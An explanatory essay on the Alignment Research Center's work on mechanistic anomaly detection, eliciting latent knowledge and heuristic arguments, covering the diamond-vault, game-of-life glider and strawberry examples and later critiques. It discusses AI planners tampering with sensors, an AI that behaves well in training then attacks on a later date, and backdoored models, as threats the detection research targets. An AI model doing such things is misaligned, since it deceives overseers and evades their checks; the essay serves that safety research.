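# The Alignment Research Center's late-2022 posts on explaining model behavior and telling mechanisms apart

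## The problem the posts address and the plan behind them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In December 2022 its founder, Paul Christiano, published three linked posts about explaining what happens inside a trained model. In the first, *Finding gliders in the game of life*, dated 1 December, he asks whether one can locate an object in a simulated world by looking for the reason that two sensors tend to fire one after the other. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* he asks whether finding such reasons must take more computation than finding and running the model. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* he asks whether, when a computation can reach the same output in two clearly different ways, some fast procedure can always determine which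 way it took.

All three posts build on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a longer post from 25 November 2022 in which Christiano described joint work with his colleague Mark Xu.

### The diamond and the cameras

Suppose a diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, its owner wants a system to protect it, and a machine-learning model can predict very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The simplest design, which Christiano told a commenter he had in mind, goes through the possible actions, uses the model to predict the consequences of each, and carries out one whose predicted pictures look good. Bolting the vault door leads to pictures of a diamond, but so does letting a thief take the diamond while the cameras play a recording. The planner compares only pictures, so nothing in it favors the first action over the second. Actions like the second, which make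 the measurements look good without making the measured situation good, are called sensor tampering.

Better planning makes this worse, because a powerful search will tend to find ways to tamper if tampering is easier than guarding the diamond. The owner can patch the cameras after discovering each trick, but Christiano warns that repeated patching may produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. The diamond stands in for human safety. In an interview about this research on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Xu imagined one surviving human, locked in a box with access to every sensor ever made, who still could not tell that everyone else was dead.

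A model that correctly predicts doctored footage presumably has to keep track of the doctoring, so in that sense it "knows" something the footage doesn't show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem, called ELK, of getting an AI to report what it knows about a situation beyond what its sensors show.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the vault?", on answers that people have supplied. But two very different reporters can fit those answers equally well. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, reports what happened according to the model's internal state. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person looking at the footage would answer. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, but differ when tampering is good enough to fool people. People would label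 those cases "safe", so including them in the training data would reward the human simulator, while excluding them would leave no data that distinguishes the two reporters.

ARC expected that simply training a classifier would work in toy versions of the problem, such as a grid with a pushable diamond and two cameras, because nothing in them makes the human simulator easier to learn.

### The normal reason

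The November 2022 proposal does not need human labels for tampering. It assumes a model that predicts well on a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and always actually stays there. The model's predictions then show a very specific regularity, in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, different cameras show consistent views of it, and it hardly changes over time. Whatever accounts for this regularity is the "normal reason" for the diamond to appear on camera. For a new action, the method checks whether the diamond appears in the predicted footage for that same reason.

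Christiano distinguishes two senses of "reason" here. In the first, which he calls the teleological explanation, the model predicts stable diamonds because training fitted it to reality, and real diamonds stay put. This is true, but it applies equally to an accurate prediction of faked footage, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two. The second, the mechanistic explanation, treats the model as a set of weights (the numbers fixed by training), regardless of where they came from, and traces how this computation produces this pattern on this range of inputs. Because the weights determine everything the model does, such an explanation should be possible without mentioning training.

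Its contents will vary from model to model. A crude predictor might use objects as its basic units, with a built-in rule that their properties persist. A more elaborate one might simulate light and matter, in which case the diamond's persistence would follow indirectly from photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

In the case of the elaborate predictor, if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture does not change. The usual explanation is that the diamond's atoms are in a stable arrangement, but here the arrangement was not stable. The picture stayed the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation would be wrong even if the replica were accurate to the last atom. Atoms in a diamond ordinarily stay where they are because small disturbances cannot dislodge them,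 whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to end with the same arrangement of atoms. Christiano thinks it plausible to define any action that keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason as "not stealing the diamond".

The same idea might catch an AI that behaves well only while it is being tested. In the interview with Filan, Xu discussed a system that checks the date every day, is trained only up to day 40, and attacks on day 50. Any full explanation of its perfect behavior in training has to include that the date check always gave the same result, which stops being true on day 50. That change could set off an alarm even if nobody knew what the system was going to do next. Xu conceded that there could also be false alarms, since a model that had only seen dates before 2023 might trigger one in 2024.

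In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of the November post, a reader posting as Vaniver objected that people often want things to happen for unusual reasons. A new cancer drug, for example, does not cure anyone "for the normal reason", since there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not be healthy for the normal reason. That requires a way to identify the patient's health separately from whatever caused it, and he was less sure of his strategy for doing this than of the research direction as a whole. *Finding gliders in the game of life* returns to this problem.

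Ramana Kumar's worry goes deeper, I would say, if only because it concerns the central test itself.

A mechanistic explanation uses the model's own concepts, which may not match human ones. For example, what looks like object permanence inside the model might be a group of circuits that merely behaves like it on the training data. The explanation might then still hold on a new input even though the diamond is gone. Christiano replied that he could not construct such a case and asked for a concrete one, specifying what has happened in the vault and which circuits would cover both the ordinary situation and the theft. He also granted that nobody could settle the question confidently without a satisfactory notion of a heuristic argument, his candidate for what an explanation is.

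### Arguments weaker than proof

A mathematical proof would be the strictest kind of explanation, but Christiano did not expect one to be available. For a model that resembles a physical simulation, he saw little hope of proving from the weights that a diamond present now will probably be present a moment later. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed using heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic argument uses deduction, as a proof does, but fills the gaps with a default guess that later considerations can overturn. This guess, the presumption of independence, is to estimate the average of the product of two quantities X and Y as the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], when nothing is known about how they are related.

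The posts' main example is estimating how many numbers x between 10,000 and 10,100 are such that x and x + 2 are both prime. Near 10,000, about one whole number in 9.2 is prime (ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2). If x being prime and x + 2 being prime were independent, each x would have a chance of about 1/9.2 × 1/9.2, or a little over 1 in 100, of giving such a pair. We would therefore expect about one pair among the hundred candidates.

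The interval contains four twin prime pairs, the first being 10,007 and 10,009. Luck may account for part of the gap between this count and the estimate. Another part arises because the estimate ignored that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Over long ranges, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

Sometimes the correction shows that the estimate was completely wrong. Applying the same reasoning to x and x + 1 also gives an estimate of about one prime pair in the interval and infinitely many overall. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for luck, but not for the chance that someone will later point out a relation the argument overlooked.

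Heuristic arguments are fallible, but they are usually far easier to find than proofs. A proof has to rule out every correlation that might invalidate the conclusion, while a heuristic argument has to account only for those that someone has noticed. Christiano and colleagues doubted that researchers can reasonably expect formal proofs of even very simple properties of very small neural networks. Interpretability research tries to make the workings of models understandable to people, but some models may not work in a way people can understand. A computer could check a formal heuristic argument without a person having to read it.

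The other alternative is to run the model many times, which shows how often something happens but not why. Sampling also fails for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, whereas an argument based on the structure of the computation can often distinguish them in exponentially less time.

Under the weaker standard, a valid argument can make an estimate less accurate. For example, suppose three unknown numbers are each either +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the new estimate is further off. Someone who selects arguments in order to mislead can therefore usually succeed.

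The method was also unfinished. The paper lists six properties that a program for weighing heuristic arguments should have, including that its estimates add up properly and respect proofs. The researchers knew of no program with all six. Their best attempt sometimes gave a negative estimate for the average of a squared number, though such an average can't be negative.

### Three steps and a forecast

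In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* Christiano divides the work into three steps:

1. Formalize heuristic arguments, so that "explanation" has an exact meaning.
2. Find explanations for important model behaviors, specific enough to separate a real face in front of the camera from a picture that someone has put there.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behavior is due to a given explanation.

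In the diamond example, step 1 is to define what would count as a normal reason, step 2 is to find that reason in the model's weights, and step 3 is to test a proposed action against it.

Christiano considered all three steps very difficult. He had some intuition for why steps 1 and 3 should be possible, and he forecast significant progress on them within six months, by about mid-2023. For step 2 he had "no simple intuitive story", and he called it the natural candidate for the main technical risk. ARC still planned to give the search for explanations closer to 30% of its effort than 70%, largely because it is much easier to discuss whether explanations can be found once it is clear what they are. In the Alignment Forum discussion, he said that if the whole approach failed, the most likely reasons were that ARC could not define explanation (step 1) or could not find explanations for the behaviors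 that matter (step 2).

In another exchange there, Charlie Steiner suspected that the plan needs a second AI to judge whether the first is reasoning normally, and then perhaps a third to judge the second. Christiano agreed that training a second AI to say whether something is weird would not sound like progress. But he described the search for an explanation as a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so nobody would have to trust whatever did the searching. This answer works only if step 1 succeeds, because without an exact definition of an explanation there is nothing to check a proposed one against.

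The agenda continued past the forecast period. In *Returning to ARC*, a later note on his return as executive director, Christiano said his main focus for another six months would be building techniques to find mechanistic explanations and use them against misalignment.

### Why strange counterexamples count

ARC judges its ideas by the worst case. Christiano hopes for a "decisive" solution, which would mean stating some robust assumptions about machine learning, proving that a method has certain desirable properties under those assumptions, and arguing convincingly that these properties remove the existing reasons to fear that AI may deliberately disempower humanity. By this standard, one failure that fits the assumptions is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely it is in practice. Christiano told commenters that a counterexample could use fictional physics, and that he was happy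 to assume an AI whose internal concepts were as mismatched and weird as possible.

The hard case in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is a test for prime numbers that certain non-primes also pass. Christiano concedes that a pathological example of two mechanisms that no fast procedure can tell apart might interest only theorists, and that it would leave open how to measure such failures and limit the damage. But it would still refute the general claim that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart quickly, and ARC would then have to find a more specific feature of sensor tampering to rely on.

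Christiano attributed only a minority of ARC's expected impact to decisive solutions. He defended setting such a high bar partly as a healthy way to work that helps researchers iterate more efficiently. He accepted that if a decisive solution were clearly impossible, ARC should change its approach and would have strong reason to do more empirical work. He was already encouraging other groups to run experiments. The cleanest one he proposed was to train a model with a hidden backdoor, an input pattern that triggers abnormal output, and then test whether a detection method can recognize the inputs that trigger it.

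## How an explanation picks out gliders in the game of life

The vault example leaves the "normal reason" vague because nobody can write down how a model of a real vault would work. *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a world simple enough that Christiano could write out the reason and check which cases it covers.

### Two sensors and a traveling object

John Conway's game of life, devised in 1970, takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. All cells update at once. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps, unless other live cells disturb it.

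Imaginary scientists watch this world through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A sensor fires whenever its cell is alive. The scientists don't know the rules and can't see the rest of the grid, but they notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A, which they call an A-B pattern. In Christiano's illustrative numbers, each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, the pattern would occur on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps, but it occurs on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a "glider" without knowing what it consists of.

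The scientists then train a model to predict the sensor readings, and the model reproduces the surplus of A-B patterns. Christiano supposes that it does so by filling a large grid at random with 10% live cells, running the rules for 1,000 steps and outputting the readings of the two sensors. Gliders therefore exist somewhere inside the model's computation, and the scientists hope to find them through a heuristic argument for why A-B patterns are common.

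The most naive argument treats every cell as independent of every other at every step. If a fraction p of cells is alive now, the fraction alive at the next step is

56p³(1−p)⁵ + 28p³(1−p)⁶.

Exactly three of a cell's eight neighbors can be alive in 56 ways, and the cell will then be alive whatever its present state. Exactly two can be alive in 28 ways, and the cell then survives only if it is already alive. Christiano gives only rounded results, so the formula is reconstructed from the rules. Starting from 10%, it gives 4.8%, then about 0.7%, then about 0.003%.

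The 4.8% is exact because the starting cells are independent. The later figures are much too low because, after one step, live cells tend to be next to other live cells, and some clusters, known as ash, stay forever. The more important problem here is that if all cells are independent, then so are A and B, which leaves the surplus of A-B patterns unexplained.

Christiano improves the argument by adding a chain of events. The random starting grid contains a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. The naive argument implies that the cells ahead of the glider will probably be empty. Under the game's rules, a glider on the right diagonal will then pass through A and, 100 steps later, through B. He concludes that A-B patterns should occur on about 0.004% of steps.

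He doesn't derive the 0.004%, but a simple count reproduces it. A glider heading in a given direction cycles through four shapes, each with five live cells. Five particular cells are all alive with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, so the four shapes together give 0.004%. The count ignores the cells that must be dead, and requiring just the other four cells of the glider's 3 × 3 box to be dead would lower the figure to about 0.0026%. Using the rate per cell as the rate per timestep is also approximate, because a passing glider can trigger a sensor on more than one step, and gliders on neighboring diagonals can trigger it too.

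The estimated rate is forty times the rate under independence and a little under half the observed rate. It is too low partly because it leaves out gliders that form after the start. It also underestimates how much ash lies in the way, which pushes the estimate up. Christiano thought the estimate "still not very good" but sufficient for his purpose, because the argument now includes gliders, which the scientists were looking for.

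### Checking whether a glider was responsible

The explanation is short enough that the scientists could read it and work out that a glider is a certain pattern of five cells. Christiano wants a test that doesn't rely on people understanding the explanation, so that it could also work for a model with trillions of parameters.

The test is easy in this case. The explanation is that the five cells of a glider appear and nothing blocks their path. Given a new A-B pattern, the computer checks inside the simulation whether both events happened. If they did, the explanation captures this instance, meaning that those events produced it. If not, the pattern was a coincidence or had some other cause. For example, when one glider crosses A and a different glider crosses B 100 steps later, the sensors show the usual pattern, but the explanation does not capture it.

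For most heuristic arguments, one has to ask how much of an instance the argument captures, because the argument will not be a list of events to check. ARC was "tentatively optimistic" that this question has an answer in general. It was more confident about one scheme, cumulant propagation, which carries statistical summaries such as averages, variances and correlations through a computation step by step.

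*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a version of this as an experiment. The grid would be 100 × 100, with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75), and an agent could insert gliders at the boundary. In every training example where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has traveled from one to the other. The task would be to distinguish these cases from ones where two gliders happen to arrive with the right timing, and then to use the distinction to choose actions, namely clearing the debris from between the sensors and sending one glider down the diagonal. Christiano expected that a model would also have to be trained to predict something like the full state of the grid to learn how the world behaves.

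### Several reasons at once

A realistic explanation would include causes other than gliders. Christiano imagines one in which a glider produces an A-B pattern on 0.004% of steps, coincidence on 0.0001%, and an "acorn", a small pattern that keeps expanding, on 0.000001%. He wasn't sure that an acorn can do this. If the test accepts any pattern that some part of this explanation captures, it accepts every A-B pattern, and the scientists can't use it to detect gliders.

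Coincidence adds to the number of A-B patterns but not to the correlation between the sensors, so asking about the correlation instead eliminates it. Acorns still contribute to the correlation. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of it and acorns for 0.01%. In the model, both are unlabeled parts of one long series of deductions.

ARC first hoped to look for the simplest argument that explains most of the correlation, which might leave out acorns to stay short. It came to think that this would not always work, and instead adopted a rule that needs no labels and no measure of simplicity. The scientists choose a small share ε and consider every way of discarding reasons that together account for at most ε of the effect. They flag the new input if at least one of these ways leaves a set of reasons that fails to capture it.

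With a threshold of 99.9%, ε is 0.1%. Discarding the acorns from the explanation loses only 0.01% of the correlation, so the rule allows it. The remaining explanation does not capture a pattern that an acorn produced, so the rule flags that pattern. Discarding the gliders would lose 99.99%, which the rule forbids, so the explanation always captures a pattern that a glider produced. In the vault, ε must exceed the share of apparently safe diamonds in the training data that result from tampering. The planner then chooses only among actions that the rule does not flag.

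When the reasons are separate, as here, the rule flags any instance whose own reason accounts for a share of ε or less. It therefore treats harmless and dangerous rare cases alike. Christiano considered a glider that hits a piece of debris, begins to fall apart, and is then restored by hitting a second piece. Whether that counts as a glider depends on how often such rescues occur in the training data, and he expected any particular kind of rescue to be too rare to count.

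### Three ways to flag too much

Suppose ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important factors keep diamonds looking stable on camera. Christiano imagines an input that depends on "object permanence type 79927168". The rule can discard that single factor, so it flags the input, and it would flag every other ordinary input for the same reason. He considered this problem mild. One remedy is to make the training data clean enough to allow a smaller ε. Another is to have the AI propose a range of plans that rely on the factors in their usual proportions, so that discarding any one factor has little effect on the range as a whole.

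Splitting an argument into special cases is more of a threat, because it can make even a single dominant reason look like many small ones. There is always some fact X, such as the states of a few particular cells, that is true of the new input but rare in training. In the model's starting grid, four particular cells are all alive only once in 10,000 runs, and any large grid contains plenty of live cells to choose from. The argument "gliders sometimes travel from A to B" splits into "X is true and a glider travels from A to B" and "X is false and a glider travels from A to B". The second case alone still explains nearly all the training data but not the new input, so the rule flags every glider unless something forbids the split.

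Christiano saw two possible ways to forbid pointless case distinctions. One could define "capture" so that an argument that assumes X but never uses the assumption also covers inputs where X is false. Alternatively, one could fix a single explanation of the training data and allow only the deletion of its parts. If that explanation never mentions X, it has no part that depends on X to delete. He wanted the choice of explanation to resemble picking terms out of a sum rather than training a classifier that can sort cases arbitrarily. The deletion approach seems to depend on how the original explanation is found, since the problem would return if that explanation already contained pointless case distinctions.

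The hardest case is a glider gun, a pattern that emits one glider after another. If a gun forms by chance and its gliders cross both sensors, most people would say that gliders caused the resulting A-B patterns. But the rule flags these patterns, because the explanation from training includes gliders forming at random in the starting grid, and these gliders came from a gun. As Christiano put it, the scientists "really wanted a glider detector, not an anomaly detector". They could add examples with guns to the training data, but guns may appear only in worlds with advanced AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors well enough to fool whoever labels the examples.

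This is the same situation as Vaniver's cancer drug, where an unprecedented cause leads to a good result. In the vault, the equivalent is a clever new defense. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, the rule may flag a successful defense just as it would flag doctored footage. Such an alarm could still be useful, for example to call in human overseers, but Christiano did not consider it a solution to ELK.

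His proposed repair relies on having two sensors. A gun, a glider and an empty path all contribute to both firings, but the glider is the latest thing the two firings have in common. To single out the glider, he keeps the requirement that an explanation account for nearly all of the A-B correlation in training, and adds that it must account for A firing and for B firing on the new input. The rule flags the input only if some explanation meets all these conditions but fails to capture the correlation between A and B in that instance.

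Christiano hoped that no such explanation exists for the gun. To explain the training data, an explanation needs the step "if a glider passes A and meets no debris, B fires 100 steps later". To explain why B fires on the new input, it must establish that a glider passed A and met no debris. Together these already imply the A-B pattern, wherever the glider came from.

The result is different for tampering. Suppose a robber fakes the readings from a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. An explanation can include that tampering makes each reading look right while omitting that it makes the two agree. This omission makes the explanation almost no worse on the training data, where tampering hardly ever happened. The explanation then accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the rule flags the input. A clever defense passes because it works by keeping the diamond safe,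 and the explanation must include the link from a safe diamond to matching readings.

The argument is ingenious, but its rule depends on how much of a correlation an explanation captures in a single case. That quantity may not exist, because a correlation is a property of a collection of cases. ARC thought it could make sense of the quantity for cumulant propagation but did not know how much further the idea would extend. Christiano wrote that ARC was "just not sure if it will work", and by November 2022 ARC had mostly set the repair aside until it better understood explanations and how to apply them to single cases.

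### The strawberry on the plate

An appendix to the glider post applies the method to the problem of getting a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky likes to pose. Strawberries show up as a correlation among observations of red color, a certain shape, seeds, a green stem and a flavor. Christiano proposes that a strawberry is on the plate if all these observations occur and every argument that explains 99.9999% of their correlation in training also explains them in this case.

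A lab-made imitation fails the test, and so does an exact atomic replica. The replica has a strawberry's physical properties, and they produce the observations. But these properties normally occur together because strawberries share an origin, whereas in the replica they occur together because a machine copied them all, and it could have copied only some. Even a berry grown from a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome fails. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should pass, although if robots have never picked strawberries, this depends on the same unproven fix that the glider gun needs.

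Christiano at first thought the method's treatment of replicas was a bug, but later became convinced that it was right. If he asked an AI to move him across a room, he would not want it to kill him and put a perfect copy on the other side. Someone who thinks a perfect copy would still be the same person will find this less persuasive, but the method at least errs on the side of caution.

### Where the idea stood by 2026

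Christiano had expected significant progress by mid-2023 on checking whether an instance is due to an explanation. David Matolcsi, who had spent more than a year as a researcher at ARC, gave a much bleaker account in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). In his main example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, of a kind never seen in training, to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any boundary would put this on the "usual reason" side and sensor tampering on the other.

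Others at ARC agreed that such extreme cases would set off false alarms. Matolcsi feared that false alarms would be constant, and that even a slightly unfamiliar drill might set one off. He also doubted that the disagreement meant much, because there was no working algorithm whose false alarms anyone could count.

He was no more confident about catching an AI that behaves well only until it can safely attack. Mark Xu had argued that the explanation of the AI's earlier good behavior would not hold for the attack. But such an AI might do both because they help it gain power, so if "reason" is read broadly, it attacks for the same reason it behaved well. A narrow reading would catch the attack but bring back the false alarms.

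By then ARC had another idea for telling benign surprises from tampering, which relied on tampering being easy to disrupt. Deleting half the actions in a plan to doctor the footage may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing none. The cameras will still agree after the same change to an honest plan to guard the diamond, even if they show an empty vault. Matolcsi thought the idea clever and possibly useful, but only loosely connected to explanations. It also fails when an honest AI is defending the cameras against a robber who is trying to doctor them. Deleting half of the defense makes the cameras disagree, so the test would wrongly classify the honest plan as tampering. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution to it.

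ARC also studied an easier version, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and an anomaly is any case where a faster model gives a different one. This version is easier because it settles what counts as unusual. Matolcsi was pessimistic even about this version. A strong chess network may often choose the same move as a search through all possible continuations, but he could not imagine matching the network's internal activity to parts of that search.

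An ARC researcher acknowledged the criticism in the comments on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), counting false positives among the biggest objections. Meanwhile, ARC turned to a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte et al., 2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

In June 2026 Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of ARC's plan. Winer, writing for himself and not for ARC, reported that nobody had turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He could not begin to explain how the method would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but the work was mostly on hold. I put more weight on the missing conjecture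 than on any of Matolcsi's examples, because until someone states what the method should achieve, a counterexample can only count against a guess about its goal.

Christiano had not given up on the idea. When a commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked how an explanation would stay tied to what people mean, he replied that he had some thoughts on why one can point to a diamond as the cause of certain observations, but that they were "far from a complete story". He wrote in a footnote to the piece that an old post still conveyed the basic intuition for defining an AI's training goal in terms of the causes of what people observe. He said ARC had not spent much time on the idea recently because he expected finding explanations at all to be the real bottleneck.

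## Can explanations be found as cheaply as models?

Christiano could write down the glider explanation because he already knew that gliders exist. For a real model, a computer would have to search for the explanation, and *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* asks how much computation that would take.

### Searching while the model trains

Once a computer can check proposed explanations, finding one is a search problem with an objective that is easy to compute. The search may still be hard, but researchers can use the same tools they already use to produce models.

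Christiano's simplest hope was that an explanation has no more parameters than the model it explains. His example is explaining why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. No human could understand an explanation with that many parameters, but it would still be small enough to look for while the model is training.

The easiest case is an exhaustive search, which tries every possible setting of the parameters. If explanations are no larger than models, there are no more of them to try, so finding an explanation takes no longer than finding a model, as long as checking an explanation takes about as long as testing a model.

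Nobody trains large networks that way. Local search is closer to practice. It tries small random changes to a model and keeps those that reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. Here the comparison has to hold at every step, so each small change to the model must require no larger a change to the explanation. For example, a random search needs about a million tries (2²⁰) to find a change that takes 20 bits to specify. If 20 bits are also enough to update the explanation, finding the update takes about as many tries. If the update takes 60 bits, finding it takes about a trillion times as many.

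Real networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust all the parameters at once. Christiano found gradient descent more complicated to analyze than local search and gave no separate argument for it. He thought that if the reasoning works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too.

### Short rules and large patterns

Christiano himself rejected the size claim. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation of some correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Specifying which of those cells are alive can take 250 bits, and there are about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) times as many 250-bit strings as 200-bit strings. The gap has no upper limit, because the same short rules allow patterns of any size.

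His repair also counts the compute needed to run the model. Gliders cause a large correlation between the sensors only because the model's grid is big enough for them to form often by chance. At the 0.004% per cell estimated earlier, one glider appears in about every 25,000 cells of the starting grid. A search that generates random cells should therefore find a glider as quickly as the model does, with less compute than one run of the model. The same should be true of a 250-cell pattern. If it affects the sensors often enough to matter, it must keep arising when the model runs, so a search that imitates those runs should find it too.

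Coming across a glider is easier than recognizing that it matters, though. Random cells contain a vast number of other arrangements, and the search would have to test candidates with the checker until one explained the correlation. Christiano acknowledged that his account left out many complexities.

ARC was left with the conjecture that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. Christiano supported it by saying that it looked plausible and that ARC had not yet found a clear counterexample.

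### A lower bar than human understanding

Christiano considered ARC's goal relatively unambitious by the standards of interpretability research, even though the trouble researchers in that field already have explaining what networks do might suggest that the goal is out of reach.

He illustrated this with a deliberately oversimplified example. Suppose a single neuron represents whether a person is in front of the camera. In experiments, faces appear in the predicted footage when the neuron is on, and the neuron tends to turn on when one would expect a person to be there. Finding this neuron would be the hard part of explaining why the model predicts faces. If the neuron really tracks people, it also distinguishes a person from a picture placed in front of the lens.

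Christiano did not expect to find a "human neuron" in a real model. The information might be spread over many neurons or depend on them in some complicated way. But anyone trying to understand the model would have to find that arrangement, and so would ARC's search. ARC does not need the explanation to be short or readable, as interpretability researchers often do.

ARC may need more from an explanation than interpretability researchers do, because an explanation that convinces a researcher might not qualify as a formal heuristic argument. Christiano could not judge how often this would happen until ARC had defined heuristic arguments properly. He was tentatively optimistic that the likely forms of successful interpretability would be enough for ARC, and that any obstacle to ARC's approach would probably also block interpretability.

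Given this close relationship, ARC might seem to be playing a "shell game" that moves the whole difficulty of alignment into finding explanations, so that solving the other steps achieves nothing. Christiano raised this objection himself and replied that alignment traditionally involves conceptual difficulties so serious that people can't define what they want. He thought turning alignment into a well-posed search problem would remove some of that difficulty, even if the search turned out to be intractable.

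If ARC solved everything except this step, Christiano expected several benefits. Some algorithms might still find explanations in practice, even if they failed in the worst case. Interpretability would have a precise goal and a way to measure progress toward it, so developers could check whether they understood a particular model well enough. Clear cases where the search fails would help researchers see which part of the problem is hardest. He was more worried about a failure that also ruled out discriminators, since that would be a deeper problem for alignment generally.

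### Which facts need explaining?

David Matolcsi's 2025 critique concerns the definition of a good explanation, on which the search for explanations depends. When GPT-2 reads "Barack", it predicts "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history that led up to it, which are outside the network. Someone explaining the network therefore accepts that "Obama" follows "Barack" as a fact about the training text, without explaining it further. ARC calls such a fact an empirical regularity.

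But "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to" could also pass for a brute fact. Accepting it without further explanation would defeat the purpose, because the model might be behaving nicely to gain power later.

In 2025 ARC wanted to limit the search to a percentage of the computation used for training and direct it to what matters with a scoring rule, rather than draw a sharp line between the two kinds of fact. Matolcsi doubted that such a rule was possible. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects the two. A rule that rewards deeper explanations could lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, and the search might use up its computation before it reached anything related to deception.

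A rule can also accept explanations that are too shallow. "A very competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains honest guarding and sensor tampering equally well. Yet it is hard to explain a world full of agents without steps of this kind. Matolcsi himself explains the food in his local store by saying that competent employees have the job of stacking the shelves.

Matolcsi also doubted ARC's assumption that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe that the conjecture is false or that everyone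 has missed its simple explanation, which he called an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

Christiano answered the point about brute facts in a 2026 comment, after his return to ARC. He said that when Matolcsi was writing, ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts as brute, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. That was worrying because ARC might then treat "the model tells the truth" the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. In chess, for instance, it should be possible to work out how much losing the queen reduces a model's chance of beating a given opponent, and more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

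Under the new plan, nobody has to choose which behaviors to explain. A model with a trillion parameters would get one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, built up during training, that helps answer typical questions about the model. The plan also relies on a family of estimators that become more accurate as they use more computation. These estimators work out the many unimportant details when a question requires them, so the explanation has to contain only the model's structure. A very specific question may need extra information about as long as the question itself.

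Facts about the outside world still have to come from data, and Christiano proposes preferring simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple to state, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not assume it. Winer gives another reason to treat data and models differently. Training has heavily optimized a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized nature that way.

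The reply handles Matolcsi's Newton example well, at least inside a computation, because it removes the need to choose how to allocate the search budget. It also makes the task much larger. Christiano accepted that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. He also conceded that a version of the budget question remains for facts about the data, which ARC has studied less. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

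### Matching random sampling

ARC now has a concrete standard for an explanation. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. An explanation is good enough if it lets an algorithm estimate that average at least as accurately with a similar amount of computation. The matching sampling principle, as Neyman and colleagues call it, is the belief that such explanations always exist.

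Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator that does at least as well in at most a constant multiple of that time. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation that is at most a constant multiple of the weights' length. To keep the explanation from simply containing the answer, the full version requires the estimator to be accurate on randomly chosen questions about the network.

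The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Winer describes the central rule as never assuming that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a simple argument gives 0 as the estimate of a network's average output, and the network then outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs examined. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because the estimate of 0 still applies to the inputs that haven't been examined. If the output is always 1, the explanation has to show why. The rule matters for safety because a deceptive model may behave well on every input that anyone tries.

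Neyman and colleagues expect an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to far outperform it on highly structured networks. In their example, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure the combined probability. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can instead estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

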